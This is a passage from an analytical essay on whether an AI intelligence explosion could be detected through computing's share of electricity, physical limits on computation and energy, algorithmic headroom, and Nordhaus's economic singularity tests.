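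The third scenario is more surprising because it involves the kind of physical growth that the share should reflect. If AI systems and robots build mines, factories and vehicles as well as data centres, all uses of energy may grow at the same rate. Computing power could then rise tenfold without changing the share, which could even fall if heavy industry grew faster than computing.

In practice, a software explosion would probably change the share slightly. Cheaper AI would increase demand for computation, and companies would try to build more data centres, but construction would lag far behind the software. Some users might instead do the same work with less electricity. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmology and the meaning of life, describes how complex systems tend over the long run to do more with less energy, time and space, which the designer Buckminster Fuller called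 "ephemeralization". If advanced AI continued this tendency, its growth would be mostly inward in Hutter's sense.

The building boom is close to what happened in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate project, committing $500 billion and aiming for 10 gigawatts by 2029. At full use, 10 gigawatts would add about 0.3 percentage points to computation's share of world electricity. Sharma cites reports that the project has moved partly towards leasing data centres, and leasing a site that already runs at full power adds nothing to that share. Revenue from AI may help pay for such projects, which is a kind of feedback, but this feedback doesn't depend on the technology being intelligent, since railways also used income from fares to build more track.

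### Why the curve must bend

Computation's share of electricity cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. Six doublings would raise it from 1.5% to 96%, which would take 30 years if the share doubled every five years and six years if it doubled every year. Growth would have to slow well before the share reached 96%, because the sixth doubling would cut the electricity left for homes, factories and transport from 52% of the total to 4%.

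AI progress could still be fast after the bend. If the share stops at 24% while total power grows by 5% a year, operations per joule grow by 40% a year, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute still grows more than fourfold every year. The limits on the other factors are also much further away. Erdil and Besiroglu see room for energy use to grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a rough estimate of at least five orders of magnitude for training efficiency.

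A simple way to remove the ceiling is to divide the electricity used for computing by the electricity used for everything else, instead of by the total. This ratio is 0.015 when the share is 1.5%, 1 when the share is 50%, and 24 when it is 96%. If other uses stay constant, the ratio grows exponentially whenever the electricity used for computing does. This change does not account for the three missing factors.

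### Problems of counting

The share of physical resources devoted to computation depends on what counts as a computer. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the world's 8.1 billion brains use roughly 160 gigawatts, more than three times as much as all data centres used in 2024. The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* treats neurons and electronics as parts of one global computing network, in which neurons still hold most of the intelligence. An index that included brains would rise by less than a quarter if data-centre power doubled. Excluding brains makes the index far more sensitive to AI, but the share then covers only machines and does not measure how much of the world's thinking they do.

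A still broader definition would make the measure useless, because bacteria would have passed the threshold long before anyone built a computer. The blog post *the singularity* counts the copying of DNA in living cells as computation and estimates it at 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations per second, which is 50 times the level at which, according to the post, things on a planet start to get interesting.

Limiting the count to electronic machines still leaves awkward cases. Statistics on data centres miss phones and laptops, which draw their power in homes and offices. Leaving out cryptocurrency mining can create a false signal of growth. For example, miners using 100 TWh a year might sell their sites to AI companies, which replace the specialised mining chips and use the same amount of power. Computing would then appear to grow by about a quarter if the statistics had excluded mining, but its share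 would not change if they had always included it.

The largest uncertainty is how much data-centre computing is AI. Much of the rest serves video, payments and business software. Sharma estimates AI's share of computing at 5% to 30% in 2024 and 20% to 60% by 2030. Applied to the IEA's electricity figures, these ranges mean that AI's electricity use could grow between 1.5-fold and 27-fold over the six years. Annual growth could be between 7% and 74%, and the doubling time between 15 months and ten years. A measure this uncertain can't distinguish ordinary growth from a boom, let alone detect acceleration.

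The division of computing power between uses can also change much faster than the total. Genewein and colleagues think a developer with human-level AI researchers could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by taking computing power from other work. It is therefore important to measure how each company divides its computing power, which a world total does not show.

Cooling and power conversion create a smaller error. Data centres typically use between 1.2 and 1.5 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers. A site that improved from 1.5 to 1.2 could run 25% more computing on the same supply without changing the share. Sharma's estimate for 2024 subtracts this overhead even though the assumed efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule already allows for cooling, so it seems to count cooling twice. The effect is small compared with the sixfold range for AI's part of the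 total.

The amount of computing can grow without more hardware if some chips are idle. If a third of the world's AI chips sat idle and developers put them all to work, computation would rise by half without any construction. Electricity use would rise too, though by less than half if the idle chips had already been drawing some power. The share of resources devoted to computation would not change if it were measured by installed chips.

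Even the number of operations per joule is ambiguous. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, performs about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule on high-precision scientific work. Nvidia's B200 chip, announced in 2024, has a nominal peak of 4 × 10¹³ with the low-precision numbers that some AI models use. That is nearly three orders of magnitude higher, mostly because low-precision arithmetic is easier. The B200's 2026 successor has a lower peak, 2.5 × 10¹³, because it draws about twice as much power. An analyst who relied on single-chip specifications would therefore record a decline in efficiency, although the new chip moves data almost three times as fast and Nvidia says that complete systems are more efficient in use.

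A single secret data centre would be too small to notice in the world total. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 9 TWh, or 0.03% of the world's electricity, which is less than the rounding error in a figure of 1.5%. Yet in three and a half days it would use 83 GWh, which is Sharma's estimate of the energy needed for one of the largest training runs of 2026.

Statistics also arrive late. Sharma's paper, published in May 2026, used 2024 as its baseline year for data-centre electricity. That year had ended some 17 months earlier, and the software scenario goes from 1 to 512 in the same length of time. Grid operators measure total demand almost continuously, but they cannot tell from the total which customers are computing. Regular reports from large data centres would shorten the delay.

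National and regional shares change more easily than the world share, and the changes may have little to do with AI progress. A 1.2-gigawatt site uses about 29 gigawatt-hours a day, and the whole of Estonia uses about 21. If a company built such a site in Estonia, the site would account for nearly 60% of the country's electricity use but add only 0.04 percentage points to the world share. If a similar site closed elsewhere, the world share would not rise at all. Local shares are therefore poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, though they are good evidence of strain on a particular grid.

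### The case for measuring it anyway

Unlike most measures of AI progress, the share can be measured without deciding what intelligence is or how to put it on a scale. Electricity use, for example, can be read from a meter. Converting computing power into an equivalent number of minds is much less certain. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, expressed the world's computers in human brains, using published estimates of a brain's computing power that ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The world's hardware, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second or more, was therefore equivalent to anything from a tiny fraction of one brain to millions of brains. Sharma's narrower range for the brain still spans a factor of 100.

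Outsiders can also estimate the share without access to any AI model, because a few hundred gigawatts of electricity demand is much harder to hide than a new algorithm. Utilities need to know how much power their customers use, and large data centres need grid connections or their own power stations.

A physical expansion on that scale would be clear despite most of the counting problems. If Terafab met its target and new power stations supplied one full year's output of its chips, computing's share of the world's electricity would rise from 1.5% to about 25%. Whether the statistics include phones or overstate cooling by 30% would hardly matter for a change that large. The rise would not prove that AI had caused the expansion, but governments would have good reason to investigate whether it had.

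Hutter also gives a reason to expect that an intelligence explosion would eventually use more physical resources. He argues that when many AI systems compete, those that seek more computing resources will spread at the expense of those that do not. Better algorithms would help them, but more hardware would remain an advantage. People would eventually compete with computers for the same energy and materials. If he is right, even an explosion that began in software would in time raise the share of physical resources devoted to computation, though perhaps years after the fastest progress.

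The measure would be more useful alongside two other figures. Total power used for computing, in watts, would show an industrial explosion in which computing and other uses of resources grow at the same rate, leaving the share flat. Production of AI chips, in watts of capacity per year, would show growth earlier, before the chips start drawing power from the grid.

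## Physical limits that the resource share assumes

Computation's share of electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the amount of computing possible at that share depends on how many operations computers perform per joule, how much power people generate, and how efficient algorithms are. If all three stayed at recent levels, data centres could double their computing about six times before they used all the world's electricity. If everything rose to the limits that Forethought proposes for an economy confined to the Earth, effective compute could double about 80 times. Claims that computing is close to its ceiling, or far from it, therefore depend on which limits the observer assumes, often without stating them.

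### Operations per joule

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in heat. The argument takes a few steps. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state. The entropy of a system with *W* possible states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature *T* that gain requires heat of

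*E* = *kT* ln 2

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd explains the same result through information. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the erased bit must move either to another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Converting this to FLOP requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. Forethought assumes that each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, so Forethought rounds the total to 10. This gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

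Both figures in that comparison are uncertain. The gap is 7.5 orders of magnitude if current efficiency is 10¹² FLOP per joule, which Sharma assumes for real AI workloads, and just under 6 if it is 4 × 10¹³, the nominal peak of Nvidia's B200. Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption, because real circuits discard many intermediate results. If an operation erased 3,000 bits, the ceiling would drop to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule.

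Conventional chips will reach their own efficiency limit well before the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. That is around 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time and thousands of times below the Landauer figure.

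Part of the shortfall comes from the transistors. A switch that used only the Landauer energy to hold its state would flip at random far too often, and reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times as much. A four-bit multiplication also needs many switches. Ho and colleagues started from a circuit of about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, and allowed for up to 3,000 switches to include control circuits. There would then be between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per joule, counting only the energy used by transistor switching.

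The rest comes mostly from wires. Sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire, and the charge needed per centimetre has hardly changed in one or two decades. Better insulating materials could cut it by a factor of four at most. Moving data already takes more energy than computing with it. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules, while fetching one bit from memory uses about 5,000. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations on it.

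Processor efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. At the slower pace, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take 58. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that chips would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years, but it extrapolated from a doubling time of 1.57 years, so the early end of that range now looks too early.

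Refrigerating a computer on Earth does not lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. By the formula, erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth of the heat it releases at 300 kelvin. But the refrigerator has to pump that heat back up to 300 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator would use enough work to cancel the reduction exactly. Only a computer that can shed heat directly into cold surroundings, such as deep space, would keep the benefit.

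### Reversible computing

Under Landauer's result, a logical operation must dissipate *kT* ln 2 of energy only if it loses information. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must do so. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output, and in principle it can work without releasing heat. An AND gate loses information because it returns 0 for three different pairs of inputs.

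Engineers can avoid the loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. A machine can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run it backwards to clear its working space without erasing anything.

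Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit, but the machine takes roughly twice as many steps and needs more memory while it runs. Its circuits must also be adiabatic, meaning that they move charge slowly enough to recover most of the energy. The loss per operation in such a circuit falls roughly in proportion to speed, so running ten times slower saves about nine tenths of the energy but requires ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum post by the engineer Jacob Cannell, adds that reversible designs are larger, more complex and less tolerant of noise, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of synchronizing their parts. Correcting errors also discards information, so the machine must still erase some.

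Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs from their estimate because chipmakers would have to redesign their devices substantially. If such designs became practical, electricity would be a weaker measure of computing. Operations per joule would no longer have a known thermodynamic limit, and chips would be the scarce resource, so computing could increase greatly and take up a larger share of materials or factory capacity while its share of electricity barely changed.

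### Bounds on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast any physical system can change. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin asked how many distinct states an isolated system can pass through each second. Two quantum states are fully distinct when they are orthogonal, meaning a measurement can always tell them apart. A computer has to move from one such state to another to flip a bit.

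*Spacetime foam* (2008), a physics paper, gives a short version of the proof. Let *S* be the overlap between the starting state and the state at time *t*. Its real part is a weighted average of cos(2π*E*ₙ*t*/*h*), where the *E*ₙ are the system's possible energies above the lowest one and *h* is Planck's constant. For any *x* from zero upwards, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Averaging over the energies gives

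Re(*S*) ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im(*S*)

where *E* is the average energy. Once the system reaches an orthogonal state, both parts of *S* are zero, and the inequality reduces to *t* ≥ *h*/4*E*. A system with average energy *E* can therefore perform at most 4*E*/*h* elementary operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains.

Lloyd applied this bound to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which permits 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among parallel circuits would not raise the total, because each circuit would have less energy and run more slowly. An ordinary laptop falls far short of this limit because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its atoms and because it uses billions of electrons to represent one bit. To use all its energy for logic, a machine would have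 to convert its mass into energy, and its contents would resemble a plasma at around a billion kelvin.

In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit of *mc*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which is a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, the quantum rule relating energy to time, so the Margolus–Levitin theorem is the safer basis.

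The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's figure for the same computer is only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he counts the states available to hot matter and radiation in that volume.

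These figures all make poor denominators, because no threshold on such a scale could separate an ordinary decade from an explosive one. The world's data centres could perform roughly one part in 10²⁸ of the computation that Lloyd's single kilogram could, and fifty years of annual doubling would raise that to only one part in 10¹³. Larger denominators would be even worse. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history.

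The Margolus–Levitin bound also concerns the energy a computer contains, whereas an electricity meter records the energy the computer turns into heat, and the two can differ enormously. The bounds are also of little help in predicting what an AI system could do. Genewein and colleagues list the Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein limits among the constraints on any superintelligence, but note that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

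### Total power

The upper limit on power varies even more than the upper limit on efficiency, because it depends on the energy source and where the heat goes.

| Level of power | Watts | Doublings from the power data centres used in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2024 | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| World electricity, 2024 | 3.2 × 10¹² | 6 |
| World primary energy, 2024 | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 |
| Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |
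| 3,000 times present energy use | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 20 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 53 |

Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could expand 3,000-fold. It also assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase in the energy available to AI chips, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

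Those estimates don't include waste heat. Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat, and the planet can get rid of extra heat only by warming and radiating more. The energy a body radiates each second is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating 1% more heat requires a temperature about 0.25% higher. The Earth radiates to space at an average of about 255 kelvin, so this would be a warming of roughly 0.6 °C, before counting changes in clouds, ice and water vapour that would probably amplify it.

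Solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the land they cover. Nuclear fusion and power beamed down from satellites do add heat. Using about 60 times as much energy as today from such sources would add heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight. Using 3,000 times as much would add heat equal to about half of absorbed sunlight and, by the same formula, warm the planet by more than 25 °C. For energy sources that add heat, a tolerable ceiling is therefore closer to six doublings of present energy use than to Forethought's eleven or twelve.

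Moving computers into space avoids heating the Earth, but they still have to radiate their heat away. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need at least a square kilometre of two-sided radiator. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but either the chips would have to tolerate the heat or the data centre would have to use energy to pump it away.

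Ord counts some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so the Sun's output is not a final limit either. But a civilisation cannot expand faster than light, so the volume it controls can grow no faster than the cube of time. Exponential growth on Earth or around the Sun would have to give way to much slower growth.

### How fast power and chips could grow

A distant physical limit affects a metric only if growth can approach that limit within a useful period. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* considers how quickly physical production could expand if AI systems and robots did the work. It predicts three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Robots would then run factories that make more robots. Very small machines might eventually take over production, since small objects are faster to build.

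Its estimate for the robot stage rests partly on American manufacturing, where factories and machines produce goods worth about half their own value each year. At that rate, industry could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The other calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. That result ignores the cost of building new factories quickly. Factories now take one or two years to build, and doubling the robot population in five months would require finishing them in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to about a year. Elsewhere, the same article gives an estimate of a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every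 two years during their growth, so a one-year doubling time seems near the optimistic end.

Growth could then accelerate. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. The estimate of the fastest plausible pace is based on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that self-reproducing machines with brains can multiply that fast, although animals, unlike robots, don't need chip factories to reproduce. Forethought acknowledges that other equipment could slow the whole process if it did not become cheaper as quickly as robots.

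| Initial doubling time | Years to reach 3,000 times present energy use at a constant pace | Years if the doubling time halves after every third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 6 |
| 2 years | 23 | 11 |
| 5 years | 58 | 28 |

Even the fastest case in the table takes several years, compared with 17 months for nine doublings in the software scenario discussed earlier. An industrial explosion would probably be slower at first and would start later.

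Construction time also delays the signal. If orders for data centres double every year and each site takes two years to build, three quarters of all the capacity ever ordered is still under construction. Computing's power use would quadruple over the next two years even if orders stopped today. The delay does little harm while growth is steady, because installed capacity grows at the same rate as orders.

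The delay matters when the growth rate changes. If orders began to double every three months, they would grow 256-fold in two years while power use stayed on its old trend. Permits, grid applications and orders for chipmaking machines would show the change much sooner than electricity use.

Davidson and colleagues note that factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to match the existing stock of AI chips takes much longer. If Nvidia's revenue from AI chips is a fair guide, that stock has recently doubled in about a year.

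Construction delays may also hold back AI systems that already exist in software. Burtsev models this with the ratio of the physical computing capacity available when software first reaches human level to the capacity needed to run that software. With a ratio of 2, there is enough hardware for human-level AI, but a shortage slows the move to superintelligence. With a ratio of 0.75, the shortage delays human-level AI too. The shortage does not weaken the feedback from AI to AI research at a given level of capability in either case. A levelling-off in computing's share of electricity could therefore mean that power lines and cooling plants are late, even though the feedback that an observer wants to detect has not weakened.

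### Algorithms

No law of physics gives a limit on how efficient algorithms can become, so estimates of how much they can improve rely on comparison with people. Davidson's estimate, which Forethought published in February 2025 as a rough research note, starts with human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train, and that each of its operations would be about as useful as one in the brain. On these assumptions, training GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than raising a human. Davidson added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, which gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

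The starting point now looks too high. Sharma's energy estimate for one of the largest training runs of 2026 implies about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute could do research as well as a person, its training would be only 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and the total range would fall to between 6.5 and 14.5 orders of magnitude.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from August 2025, itemises the possible improvements on human learning.

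| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training on far more data than a human lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
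| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high figures to about 14. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. The gap between the first fully automated AI researchers and human learning adds another 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16.

The largest item is among the least certain. It comes from applying a rule for language models to the brain. The rule calls for about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in the model. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) and, in this calculation, takes in one piece of data per second, so by this rule it seems severely undertrained. But a second of sight and sound could just as reasonably count as thousands of pieces, which would remove much of the apparent gain.

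Forethought intends these figures to describe the room for making AI more capable with a fixed amount of training computation. The room for training an equally capable system with less computation may be much smaller, since some minimum amount must be necessary. An index that measures efficiency by the computation needed to reach a fixed test score could therefore hit its floor while capabilities were still rising quickly.

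Progress would also stop accelerating long before it reached the ceiling. Forethought assumes that *r*, the returns to research effort, declines steadily as software approaches its limits. With its median figures, *r* starts at 1.2 with 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, and falls below 1 after about two orders of magnitude of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that the economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

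Ord describes several reasons why growth might stop early. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm, or the data available during an explosion might lack information that some skills require. An explosion could also stall because of weaknesses in the system that started it. A ceiling based on human learning doesn't account for any of these possibilities, so it is better read as a guess about what is possible in principle than as a forecast of where progress would stop.

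An order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, which makes it possible to put all the estimates on one scale.

| Source of growth | Headroom in orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, current technology | about 2 | 7 to 8 | 21 |
| Chips, near the Landauer limit | about 6 | 20 to 22 | 54 to 58 |
| Energy for AI chips, from the Earth | about 5 | 17 to 18 | 83 to 91 |
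| Energy for AI chips, from the whole Sun | about 14 | 47 to 48 | over 230 |
| Algorithms, February 2025 estimate | 9 to 17 | 30 to 56 | 19 to 36 |
| Algorithms, August 2025 estimate | 6 to 16 | 20 to 53 | 13 to 34 |

The last column assumes that chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, data-centre electricity use doubles every five years, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. It is meant to show scale, since an intelligence explosion would by definition break these trends. Adding Forethought's central figures for algorithms, chips near the Landauer limit and energy from the Earth gives 24 orders of magnitude. Only two of these come from computing taking a larger share of the electricity supply, and the other 22 could happen while that share stayed constant.

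### The argument that the brain is near the limit

In the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that there is much less room for improvement than such figures suggest, because the brain is close to the best achievable combination of energy use, speed and size. Engineers call such a design Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving one property would make another worse. If Cannell is right, an AI system that matched the brain would have used up most of the possible gains in hardware, and a sudden explosion would be unlikely.

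Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell's reply, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would reduce this to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only 35 times the Landauer limit for a single bit. Cannell considers that too little energy, because a synaptic operation resembles a multiplication, has to be reliable, and requires sending a signal over some distance.

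A rough calculation supports part of this. If a synaptic operation erased 10 bits, and making each erasure reliable raised its energy 100-fold, the minimum would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Without reversible computing, a 35,000-fold improvement would then be possible, but a millionfold one would not. The dispute is over whether wiring and analogue signals require enough energy to close the remaining gap of four to five orders of magnitude, as Cannell's argument requires.

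*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, another forum post, replies that Cannell's thermodynamic analysis is flawed. Critics also questioned how much extra energy reliable erasure needs, and why a neuron must pump thousands of ions to send one signal. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a small prize that readers funded for checking Cannell's claims.

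The brain could be Pareto-optimal for an animal and still be easy to beat with a design that doesn't face an animal's constraints. A brain has to grow from a single cell, run on food and stay cool inside a skull. A data centre can use far more power, pump water past its chips and spread over several hectares.

Even if the brain is efficient, the number of artificial ones could still be large. According to a comment in *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world's entire power supply of up to 5 terawatts would support 250 million copies of a human-level AI that needed 20 kilowatts per copy. At the brain's 20 watts, the same supply would support 250 billion. If AI systems start out that much less efficient than the brain, matching it would allow a thousandfold increase in the number of copies.

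Cannell separately argues that a dramatically better algorithm for intelligence is unlikely to exist, because evolution has tested designs for hundreds of millions of years and AI researchers have arrived at similar solutions. This argument covers some of the software gains Forethought assumes, such as better learning rules, but not those that come from giving a learner more and better data than any animal could gather in one life. Thermodynamics doesn't rule out those data gains either.

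A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware limits matter much for the speed of an explosion, since the decisive step would be finding algorithms as capable as the brain's. If so, a software explosion could happen even if Cannell is right about energy. Some of Cannell's numerical bounds are also out of date. Cannell assumed that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. The data centres of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day if they were fitted with 2026 chips, about 40 times as much.

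### One level of computing against three ceilings

The world's data centres could perform 5 × 10²² FLOP per second on 47 gigawatts. What share of the maximum this represents depends on the chosen ceiling, and there are three possible ones to compare. The lowest assumes all the electricity of 2024 and the chips of 2026. An Earth-bound ceiling assumes 3,000 times present energy use and the best chips that current technology allows. The highest assumes the Sun's whole output and chips at the Landauer limit.

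| Ceiling | FLOP per second at the ceiling | Present fraction | Doublings left | Fraction after computing grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 electricity, 2026 chips | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5% | 6 | 1,500% (impossible) |
| Earth-bound maximum, best conventional chips | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole Sun, Landauer limit | 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 78 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

The figures mix different precisions and cooling allowances, which could shift each row by about an order of magnitude, but the rows differ from each other by far more than that.

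Suppose an agency decides to raise an alarm when computing reaches 1% of its maximum. Under the nearest ceiling, computing has already reached that threshold, although this does not show that AI is improving itself. Under either of the other two, computing could grow a thousandfold in a year, which would be among the most dramatic events in economic history, and still be at least tens of thousands of times too small to trigger the alarm.

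The choice of ceiling also affects how long growth seems able to last. If computing doubled every year, it would reach the maximum in 6, 32 or 78 years. Someone who assumed the nearest ceiling might dismiss an explosion as physically impossible, although that ceiling only rules out an explosion with today's power stations and chips.

Tracking the fraction's growth instead of its level avoids most of the problem. When an analyst divides this year's fraction by last year's, any fixed ceiling cancels out, so all three rows give the same doubling time. This doesn't work if the ceiling changes. If chips become ten times as efficient and computing grows tenfold as a result, the fraction of the nearest ceiling rises from 1.5% to 15% if the ceiling is still based on the old chips, but stays at 1.5% if the analyst updates it for the new ones.

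## Signs in economic statistics

Economic statistics weight each activity by what people pay for it. Unlike counts of watts and chips, they don't require anyone to choose a physical ceiling, and they count useful computation more than useless computation. Governments have also collected them for decades, which makes a change of pace easier to recognise.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether progress in computing would soon push the whole economy into ever faster growth. He placed this "singularity" at the point where growth passes 20% a year. Cheap computing is not enough to cause it. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014 without doing so, because people still need food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. Whether a singularity happens depends on how easily information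 can replace other goods and inputs.

On the demand side, Nordhaus imagines an economy with two sectors, information and handicrafts. Productivity rises faster in information, so information keeps getting cheaper relative to handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, people buy more information but spend a shrinking share of their income on it, and overall growth falls towards the handicraft rate. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts to information, and growth rises towards that sector's rate but no further.

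Nordhaus tested this with prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Information goods and services did gain share as a group, but the six categories in that group showed no consistent pattern.

Substitution in production can have a much larger effect. In a simplified version of the model,

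growth of output = *α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

where effective capital is the quantity of capital multiplied by its quality, and *α* is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, *α* equals capital's share of national income. If capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity above 1), *α* climbs towards 1 as computers improve. The economy ends up as information capital producing more information capital, and growth has no upper limit. If the elasticity is below 1, *α* falls towards zero and slow-growing labour sets the pace. In a simulation with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

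Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data ending between 2012 and 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of these tests, along with other indicators, and updates the results monthly.

| Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped, because consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
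| Rising productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive: up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Still rising on its old trend |
| Accelerating ratio of capital to output | Negative: slowly falling | Dropped, because automation could eventually lower the ratio |
| Rising information share of capital | Positive, although computer equipment was losing share | Software and research still gaining; equipment back at its level of the early 2000s |
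| Rapid productivity growth outside information technology, as a sign of hidden gains | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data on uncounted gains |

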